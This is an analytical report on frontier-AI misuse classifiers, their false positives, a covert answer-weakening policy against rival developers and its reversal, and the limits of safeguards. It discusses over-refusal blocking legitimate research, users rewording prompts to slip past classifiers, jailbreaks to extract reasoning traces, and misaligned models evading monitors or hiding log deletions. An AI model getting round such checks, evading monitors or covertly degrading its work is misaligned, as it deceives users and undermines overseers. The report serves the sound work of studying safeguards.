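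Participants pay the same price per token for Mythos 5.2 as other customers do for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also stores their data for 30 days by default, which could deter a drug company with unpublished compounds. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a coming system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some customers in the cybersecurity program can keep an existing agreement that Anthropic stores nothing, but the page mentions no such exception for life scientists.

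Anthropic also offers scientists lower prices, separately from verification. In August 2026 it opened a discounted plan to lead researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, and it offers credits of up to $50,000 per project. A biology lab could therefore pay less for Claude and still have Fable send its research questions to Opus.

OpenAI takes a similar approach but limits its program to select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It also acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

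### What a block costs a researcher

How much a fallback worsens a user's results depends on how much better Fable would have done than the model that replaces it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5. The test also covers sciences other than biology, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a biologist loses.

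Protein design is a more direct example of what ordinary users can't get. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested designs for 12 targets in the lab, and nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Fable 5.1's classifiers redirect this kind of work to Opus 5. Anthropic gives no comparable result for Opus 5, so how much users lose is unknown.

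In automated work, a block can be more disruptive than a weaker answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* ran its tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and each block produced an error instead of an answer from Opus. At the rates measured in June, an automated analysis involving biology would probably have stopped partway.

Fallbacks also make research harder to reproduce, because different models may have produced different parts of a result. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and any fallback. Another lab may still be unable to repeat the work with these records, because Anthropic can retrain the classifier at any time and the same question may then go to a different model.

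Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His account comes from one company and isn't specific to biologists. Overall, the evidence shows that the blocks were frequent and disruptive, but not how much research they delayed.

### Fewer blocks on stronger models

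Fable 5.1 kept the August biology safeguards even though the underlying model was more capable. Anthropic again judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. The Fable 5.1 system card has a section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards but no such section for biology.

The August rewrite left 15% of the original biology blocks, and Fable 5.2 cut blocks by a further 40%. If both figures cover similar traffic, 9% of the blocks at launch remain (0.15 × 0.60). But Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

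Flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5 rather than the newer Opus 5.5. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on Anthropic's protein-design test, ahead of Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and close to Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. Using Opus 5.5 as an unrestricted fallback would give everyone protein-design ability that Anthropic had limited to vetted users in September, so Anthropic restricts Opus 5.5 too.

The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise where expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Although these are opinions rather than measured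 times, they suggest that the model can save experts a great deal of work.

The plans were weak, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research with little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would detect a dangerous model in advance.

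## Classifiers against copying and building rival models

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against distillation and against the development of rival frontier models. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that it gains much of the same ability. To hinder the development of rival models, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user, but after a public outcry it gave up the secrecy within two days.

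### Distillation

A classifier protects a model only when the developer runs the two together. A rival model trained on Fable 5's answers gains some of Fable 5's ability but not its classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that it had already found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. It warned that near-frontier abilities could spread this way without appropriate safeguards.

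Flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, just as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology do. Distillation is probably harder to recognize than a question about weapons. A request to solve a math problem step by step could come from a student or from a company collecting 100,000 worked solutions, and a single request may not show which.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, guesses in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that developers struggle to prevent distillation because copiers use jailbreaks to obtain reasoning traces. These traces are the working a model writes out before its answer, and Lambert assumes they are especially useful for training. He suspects that a developer couldn't fully stop the copiers from getting them without making its model less intelligent. He also complains that Anthropic has published too little for outsiders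 to check its claims, even as people in Washington discuss acting against Chinese developers.

### Worse answers without a notice

The safeguard on model development appeared on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with frontier language model development, such as building the systems that prepare and run a model's main training, spreading that training over many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know.

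The original text, which Mowshowitz quotes, listed three ways Anthropic could do this. It could change the prompt before the model processed it. It could add a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's activations and so its behavior. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model responds.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures imply that it would affect a few organizations heavily. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be at least 3%.

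Weakening one skill without disturbing others was also difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

### Safety, competition and national security

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

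The commercial reason for these classifiers is to enforce Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that it also needed a technical safeguard because the terms do little to stop the developers most willing to break them.

After the outcry, Anthropic added a national security reason, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and the company didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimizing their chips. It also said bans on building competing systems are standard in the industry.

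Anthropic also argues in the system card that the safeguard lowers the risk of a misaligned Claude, one with goals its developers didn't intend, undermining research at another AI company. It does so by giving rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for such work. In its original form, though, the safeguard meant that Anthropic itself would be covertly weakening rivals' research.

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic restricted the model partly because it could speed up AI research, despite having judged it far from able to replace the company's senior researchers. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can save a rival months of work without replacing anyone. But they show that Anthropic applies a lower threshold to its competitors' use of the model than to the risk category in its own safety policy.

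Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI progress, the leading lab should stop doing so and let everyone else have the model. His proposal would slow the leader, but it would also help less careful developers catch up, which Anthropic said it feared most. His criticism is stronger against the claim that the policy would slow AI development as a whole.

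### What the critics objected to

Lambert accepted the cybersecurity and biology classifiers as frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the secrecy, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field, building models. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model.

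His wider concern was that the policy would take access away from people outside the leading companies whose work helps the public understand AI and keep it safe, even though it would affect only 0.03% of traffic. He also saw the policy as a way for Anthropic to entrench its lead in the name of safety.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was concerned about how the "secret sabotage" policy would affect the cause of AI safety. He says in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) that the policy strengthens the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. This is a serious problem for Anthropic, because its other classifiers also depend on customers believing that there is a good reason for a block.

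Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The published rule was narrower, covering the development of frontier language models. But a medical researcher training a large model could trigger the safeguard by mistake and, under the original design, never find out.

According to Understanding AI, other critics worried about academic research and benchmarks. Suppose Fable 5 can complete 60% of the tasks in a test of model-training skills, but the hidden safeguard cuts its success rate to 30% on half the test. A researcher would measure 45% and underestimate the model. This would also be a problem for safety research, because evaluators use such tasks to judge how much AI can speed up its own development.

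### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change on June 10, the day after the launch. Requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologized, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the passage in the system card the next day.

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert said the company had addressed a key concern quickly but had not fully restored trust.

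Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because a hidden one can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic therefore warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers, and it invited users to report mistakes through its apps or an appeal form.

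### Did the safeguards catch alignment research?

Some users suggested that Fable 5's classifiers were interfering with AI safety research. Mowshowitz quotes one who wrote that Fable 5 worked for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) as long as the user kept saying "for safety reasons" and never said "improve". Another described removing every mention of red-teaming and adversaries.

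Mowshowitz presumes that these users were mostly joking or guessing. They were writing about their own work, but neither quoted post describes a specific request that the system blocked. The second post could as easily be about the cybersecurity classifier, since "adversaries" and "red-teaming" are also common terms in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the model-development classifier should leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected, but it gives no false-positive rate for alignment work. The posts are only weak evidence that this rate is high, but they are a reason to measure it.

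### Hidden and visible enforcement compared

| | Hidden weakening | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker learns | Nothing until they test the answer | Whether each attempt got past the classifier |
| False positives | Fewer, because the safeguard can be narrow | More, because it has to withstand probing |
| Cost to a user flagged by mistake | A poor answer that looks normal | An answer from a weaker model, with a notice and a way to complain |
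| Cost to other users | Doubt about any poor answer | Little |
| Outside measurement | Scores include an unknown number of weakened answers | Testers can count the fallbacks |

Secrecy slows an attacker down. Suppose each new disguise has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, so an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. If a notice appears after every failure, 20 attempts might take 20 minutes. Without a notice, the attacker has to test whether each answer is any good. For a piece of training software, each test could take a day, so 20 attempts would take 20 days.

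Secrecy probably works least well against the developers Anthropic most wants to stop. A large AI company has other models to compare the work with and engineers who can recognize when it is poor. A student training a small model for a course has neither, so if the safeguard is triggered by mistake, they may spend days looking for an error in their own code.

Mowshowitz argues that the doubt does more harm than the blocks. In his example, people worry about 3% of queries even though the hidden safeguard affects only 0.03%. Out of 100,000 queries, that means 30 weakened answers and 3,000 that users don't trust. A visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often would produce 300 fallbacks, each labeled and answered by Opus 4.8. The 3% is his guess, but by this comparison the visible safeguard is better as long as the hidden one would make users doubt more than a few hundred answers.

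He also notes, correctly, that every AI company limits its models' answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But training changes the model for everyone, so outside testers can measure the result. The hidden safeguard would have changed the model only for some requests, and testers couldn't have known which.

Visible safeguards are easier to measure, as Anthropic's own results show. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, which helps explain the lower score. Outside testers can also count fallbacks when the system labels each one, but they couldn't have counted cases of hidden weakening.

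### One method, several purposes

Anthropic can use the same combination of classifier and fallback against bioweapons and against competitors. The system card's section on new safeguards emphasizes safety when describing the model-development safeguard, while its section on model welfare calls the original version a "competitive use" safeguard.

The policy's design also fits a mixture of motives. The published policy has no exemption for developers whose safeguards match Anthropic's, though the company could offer one if safety were its only aim. The policy also limits the classifier to frontier development and leaves most other AI work alone, which Anthropic would have less reason to do if competition were its only aim. Mowshowitz considers both motives legitimate.

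A user's purpose is harder to judge here than with chemical weapons, where almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help. Building a language model is legal, and Anthropic does it too. Anthropic planned trusted access for cybersecurity and biology at launch, but announced no equivalent for AI researchers. Letting vetted academics and safety researchers past the model-development classifier would fit Anthropic's safety argument and probably cost the company little commercially.

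The current status of both safeguards is unclear. The introduction to Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas but doesn't mention distillation or model development. This doesn't show that the company removed either safeguard. Opus 5.5 still has a related check against attempts to extract its internal reasoning. For Fable 5.2, the latest release, there is no clear evidence of whether the model-development restriction remains.

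## What carries over to new dangers, models and developers

Anthropic has used classifiers against weapons, cyberattacks, copying and the development of rival models. Its method of building classifiers carries over well from one danger to the next, but the finished classifiers do so much less well, and other developers have had to build their own.

### What developers reused and what they rebuilt

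The table shows what happened to each part of a safeguard in three changes: Anthropic's move from guarding against chemical weapons to guarding against biological weapons between January and May 2025, its use of nearly the same cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the development of comparable systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Part | New danger: chemical to biological weapons | New model: Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | New developer: OpenAI and Google |
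|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rewritten, in three categories | Reused | Written separately |
| Synthetic data | Regenerated by the same method | Reused | Made separately, and Google trained mostly on other data |
| Classifier weights | Retrained | Reused | Built separately |
| Probes | None yet | Retrained on the same data | Trained separately |
| Thresholds | Reset, with a lower target for false positives | Not disclosed | Set separately |
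| Serving code | Probably mostly reused | Probably mostly reused | Written separately |
| Bounty protocol | Reused, with new questions and larger prizes | Reused | OpenAI used a similar format with its own rules |

Anthropic publishes little about its serving code, so those entries are inferences from the company's use of the same kind of fallback for cybersecurity, biology and model development.

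The synthetic data have stayed in use as safeguard designs changed. Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that labeled examples generated from a constitution could train other kinds of safeguard, including linear probes, and Anthropic later used its data that way. The exchange classifier needed even less new work because Cunningham and colleagues could reuse their standard input classifier.

Thresholds don't carry over because the same score can mean different things in different classifiers. Suppose an old classifier scores 0.1% of harmless conversations above 0.6, and its replacement scores 2% of them above 0.6. A developer who kept the threshold at 0.6 would refuse 20 times as many harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues instead kept a target flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat and looked for the threshold that met it. Even the target may need to change for a coding agent, because WildChat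 consists of ordinary chatbot conversations.

### Why a probe needs retraining and a separate classifier doesn't

A separate classifier reads text, which every language model produces, so a developer can train it once and use it with models built later.

A probe has one learned weight for each activation it reads. If the guarded model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a probe that reads them all has 188,416 weights. A probe for a new model with 60 layers and 5,120 activations per layer would need 307,200 weights, so the old probe wouldn't work on the new model.

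The old weights can also fail when both models have the same number of activations, because two separately trained models rarely store the same information in the same place. For example, a probe might read only two activations, with weights of 1 and −1 and no constant. In the old model, a harmful token produces the activations (3, 0), which gives a logit of 3 and a 95% probability of harm. If the new model stores the same information in the opposite order, the same token produces (0, 3), which gives a logit of −3. The probe would then give the harmful token a 5% probability of harm, and it would also flag the harmless tokens.

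To fix this, the developer runs the old labeled exchanges through the new model, collects the activations and learns new weights. This takes fairly little work, since the data already exist. An old probe might still partly work on a lightly modified version of the same model, but the developer would have to test it.

### New dangers

Sharma and colleagues required their method to be flexible, as well as robust and practical. Anthropic's record suggests that the method partly meets the flexibility requirement. The company deployed a biological-weapons classifier about four months after publishing one for chemical weapons, and later extended coverage to CBRN weapons in general.

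Cybersecurity took much more effort. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It already had the data pipeline, the cascade and the probe design, which presumably saved time, but the method still needed substantial work before it could be applied to a new danger.

Rules for one danger are hard to carry over to another partly because they depend on different facts. For chemical weapons, Anthropic could use a treaty's list of restricted substances, but no list of techniques separates an authorized security test from a crime. The verification program that fills this gap needs staff and partners.

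The reasoning about attackers doesn't fully carry over either. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explains that most ways a model could contribute to a CBRN weapon involve repeated help over a long time. Its safeguards therefore weren't meant to stop single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. In cybersecurity, a single answer can be a finished tool. If each request independently has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguard, an attacker who needs one answer gets it on the first try once in 20 attempts, while one who needs ten answers gets them all on the first try about once in ten trillion. A cyber classifier with the same catch rate as a weapons classifier may therefore protect much less.

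Changing the rules can also look like improving the classifier. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, and said this was partly because the model was now allowed to be used to find software flaws. The new policy may well be better, but the part of the drop it caused is not evidence that the method separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

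Each added danger also brings its own false alarms. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic is barely noticeable, but ten of them would flag 0.5% if their mistakes didn't overlap. Broadening the rules of a single classifier raises the false-positive rate too, as happened with Anthropic's broader CBRN rules in 2025.

### Stronger models

When Anthropic announced its first classifiers, it hoped they would let it manage the risk of jailbreaks on models that had crossed its danger threshold for CBRN weapons. It could test this before it had such a model by running the bug bounty described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't need that level of protection.

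Cunningham and colleagues rely on the same idea when they compare systems that guarded different models. They argue that the guarded model makes little difference because the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier's. This is reasonable when measuring how often attackers get past the classifier, but less convincing when measuring what they gain. A stronger model can process a request in a more complicated disguise and still give a good answer, while the small classifier that guards it may no longer be able to interpret the exchange.

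The classifier therefore has to improve too. In May 2025 Anthropic listed more capable classifier models among its planned improvements, and by January 2026 it was building its classifiers from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A developer can use an old classifier to guard a new model, but Anthropic has tended to retire its classifiers within a year or so.

Stronger models also change which attackers safeguards need to stop. The May 2025 safeguards were meant to stop people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, while Fable 5's broader biology classifier was also meant to stop expert teams. Experts can check an answer themselves, so a safeguard that makes answers incomplete or unreliable does less to stop them.

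The risk also rises if the model becomes more dangerous while the classifier's catch rate stays the same. If a successful jailbreak of the new model is four times as likely to lead to serious harm, the classifier has to cut the number of attacks it misses to a quarter to keep the risk the same.

### Other developers

A developer that wants to copy Anthropic's system can use the chemical-weapons rules, loss functions, cascade and probe design that Anthropic has published. It still needs a helpful-only model to write the harmful examples, people who understand the danger, ordinary traffic for setting thresholds, and attackers to test the result.

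Classifier training data and weights are also hard to share safely. The data contain detailed harmful answers and working jailbreaks. An attacker with the weights could try millions of prompts in private and send only the ones that pass. Meta and OpenAI have released weights for general-purpose moderation models, but if a company relied on one of these to stop weapons requests, attackers could test their prompts on the same model first.

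OpenAI and Google have built their own cascades and probes, which suggests that the design suits more than one company. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, a few months after Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their probe research. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI borrowing from that research or working independently. Publication alone wasn't enough to protect every developer's models, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still be jailbroken at low cost in FAR.AI's test.

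Cost may explain some of the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models and reduce the company's margins, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He still urged other companies to take similar steps. The 5% probably refers to older designs, since Anthropic put the figure for its new system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic that month.

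The cost in dollars can be roughly estimated from Observer's figures, which put Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%. Costs were therefore at most 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Five percent of that is $135 million, or 3% of revenue. The real amount must have been much lower, because the 5% applied only to some models and the classifiers ran for only part of the year. At 1%, the limit would be $27 million. The cost of computing is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to go without classifiers. For a small company, staffing may be the larger obstacle.

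Developers can share a method for judging jailbreaks more easily than they can share classifiers. Anthropic's draft severity scale, for example, requires no access to anyone's data or weights, and it could help companies agree on which weaknesses to fix first.

### Open-weight models

A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can use the same safeguards as it would for a closed model. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards, however good the classifier or probe is.

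The Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, tried changing the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

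| | External classifier | Removing training data |
|---|---|---|
| Protects downloaded weights | No | Yes, until someone trains the ability back in |
| Can the developer update it after release? | Yes | Only by releasing another model, and the old copies remain |
| Access for vetted users | The developer can switch the classifier off | The ability is weaker for everyone |
| Cost per request | Some extra computing | None |
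| Main weakness | Jailbreaks | Related skills may replace what the developer removed |

The small drop makes sense because hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. Removing data may work better where the danger depends on specialized facts, as in parts of biology, although an attacker could supply some of those facts by pasting documents into the prompt.

The two methods can work together on a hosted model, and the second is one of the few that still has any effect on downloaded weights. Neither stops a capable open-weight model from making another company's classifiers less useful. When Anthropic examined the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, it found that Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Blocking Fable 5 from such work therefore withholds very little from an attacker who can download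 Kimi. Classifiers on closed models offer protection for about as long as those models remain more capable than open-weight ones. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for new threats.

### From users' misuse to a model's own misconduct

In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could also adapt the classifiers to threats related to model misalignment. The paper's own classifiers all concern weapons, so this is a reasonable research idea but not evidence that anyone has used the method against such threats or that it would work.

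Some existing classifiers might help against new dangers without changes. An output classifier that detects working exploits flags the text regardless of who wanted the exploit. If an AI agent began attacking another company's computers without instructions from its user, a cyber classifier could therefore flag the attack. Such attacks have occurred. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) links recent safety concerns to models that breached other companies during testing, including the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

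Other misconduct would be much harder to describe in a constitution. An agent that deletes a log file may be saving disk space or hiding what it did. The command is the same in both cases, so the classifier would also need the user's request and the earlier steps of the task, which may have run for hours.

The training data would be less reliable too. A helpful-only model can write realistic answers to questions about weapons because answering questions is its normal task, but its examples of a model deceiving its developers would only be guesses at what such deception looks like. Bounties helped correct this kind of error in the weapons classifiers by supplying attacks from real people. To test a misconduct classifier, developers would have to instruct or train a model to misbehave and hope that it resembles one that misbehaves unprompted.

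A misaligned model would also be a different opponent from a user attempting a jailbreak. The user disguises a request to fool the classifier, and the guarded model merely complies. A misaligned model could choose its own words and actions to avoid being flagged. Probes may have an advantage here because they read the model's internal activations. However, training the model on the probe's score could teach it to hide the signal that the probe detects.

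### How much of the work AI already does

Models already write most of the training data for Anthropic's classifiers, and they also invent new attacks and grade the answers. At Google, an automated search for probe designs did about as well as skilled researchers.

Generating the training conversations automatically is the main reason the method can be extended to new dangers, since developers would not want to pay specialists to write hundreds of thousands of conversations about nerve agents. It is also why retraining takes so little time compared with the rest of the work.

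People still decide what the classifier should block. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and other organizations about which threats mattered for Claude Opus 4, including at a meeting organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It keeps the details of those threats secret to avoid encouraging anyone to pursue them. A model could draft rules for a new danger, but someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether to refuse cancer researchers in order to stop a weapons program, or to answer the researchers and risk helping the program.

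People also vet the users who receive exemptions. In 2025 Anthropic required an established relationship and checked each organization's legitimacy, security and record of following its policies. AI could do much of this paperwork. The decision to trust a laboratory with dangerous answers is harder to automate, because forging an application would be an obvious tactic for someone with a good language model.

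A less obvious reason to keep people involved is that models can share blind spots. If related models write the attacks, grade the answers and serve as the classifier, and all fail to detect a certain kind of disguise, the attacking model won't produce it, the grader won't count it, and the classifier will score very well despite the gap. Human attackers have repeatedly found attacks that synthetic tests missed. But automated attackers are improving quickly, and the government testers' best results against Anthropic's systems already combined expert ideas with automated search. Soon, people may choose the target and check the result while models do nearly all the attacking.

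### Safety requirements and the November 2026 pause

Anthropic built its classifiers partly to comply with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold, or once the company can't show that the model is still far enough below it. The relevant threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Above that threshold, the policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

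Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and called classifiers central to the protections against misuse. It hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but it couldn't rule this out and wanted practice with them before they became essential. The standard also requires monitoring, quick repairs, red-teaming and a way to give trusted users access. Classifiers must work the same way on the cloud services that resell Claude, so a customer can't avoid them by buying the model elsewhere. Anthropic reserved the right to switch off the extra protections if it found that the model didn't need them.

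This supports the view of classifiers as safety infrastructure. Anthropic tied its classifiers to a level of danger, and they apply to any model that reaches it. In a later review, Anthropic said that its safety policy had pushed it to develop input and output classifiers, and that OpenAI and others adopted somewhat similar standards within months of the policy's announcement. OpenAI's biology monitor also helps the company meet its own framework's requirements. But each company writes its own policy, decides when a model has reached a threshold and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

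The pause in November 2026 is stronger evidence, because it costs money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that the hold covers some of the company's frontier models and will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News. A company that saw its filters only as a way to please customers would have little reason to delay a product over them.

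*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical essay in Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay and ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic therefore had new models to sell during the pause. This weakens the claim that the pause is a great sacrifice, though it doesn't show that the pause is fake. Most of the essay's argument about unverifiable dates concerns the separate delay in training the next model.

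The pause also suggests that, even after two years of work and several generations of design, the existing filters can't yet protect Anthropic's next models to the company's satisfaction with only a little retraining. If they could, Anthropic would have no need to hold those models back.

### Does a classifier make an early release safer?

Most improvements to classifiers have commercial value, because fewer refusals keep customers and cheaper checks raise margins. A classifier can also let a company sell a more dangerous model sooner. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", so without them the public would not have had a Mythos-class model that day.

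Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was a delay of weeks or months. That describes the choice fairly, but whether the classifier made the world safer depends on what the company would have done without it.

Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a month. A developer can launch now with a classifier that misses 5% of them and replace it after two months with one that misses 2%, or wait two months for the better one. The expected number of successful attempts over a year is as follows.

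| Choice | First two months | Next ten months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now without a classifier | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Launch now, upgrade after two months | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait two months | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Launch now with a very broad classifier that misses 1%, then upgrade | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Any classifier looks excellent next to an unguarded launch, but launching early adds ten successful attempts compared with waiting, and the benefits to everyone else have to justify them. The last row is closest to what Anthropic says it did in biology, where it blocked almost everything at launch. The reply is quite strong there, because launching early probably hurt mostly users with harmless questions, and waiting would have prevented few attacks.

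It is weaker in cybersecurity. Anthropic made its classifiers broad there too, but the government learned of a bypass within three days of the launch. A few more weeks of testing might have revealed the weakness first. Waiting would also have given software companies with early access more time to repair flaws before the public got the model.

Tech Trenches cites a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. This counts against the idea that Anthropic uses classifiers simply to release models as fast as possible. It also confirms that the classifiers had come to determine when the company could sell its best model, which gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to call them ready.

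### What each side would have to show

People who see classifiers as infrastructure could test that view by giving a team outside Anthropic the published method and a danger the team hasn't worked on, recording the staff time and computing it needs, and having independent experts attack the result. A usable safeguard within a few weeks would show that the method transfers, but if the team needed months and its own secret data, the published part would be much less useful than it seems.

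They would also need to show that protection doesn't weaken when the classifiers refuse less. Anthropic announced large reductions in blocks in August and November 2026 but didn't publish catch rates for the old and new classifiers on the same attacks. An outside tester such as CAISI or AISI could measure both versions and publish only the two catch rates, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

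A seat belt can help sell a car and still save lives, so showing that safety sells does not show that a classifier is mainly a product feature. People who hold that view would need cases in which commercial pressure changed the protection itself. For example, a company might have loosened a classifier after complaints and seen its catch rate fall, or gone ahead with a launch after the safeguard failed a test the company had set in advance.

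Anthropic could use the pause to provide such a test by publishing the standard its misuse filters must meet before it releases the next model, letting outsiders measure the filters against that standard, and withholding the model if they fail. If the company instead ends the pause by announcing that the filters are now good enough, outsiders will know no more about its reasons than they did in November.
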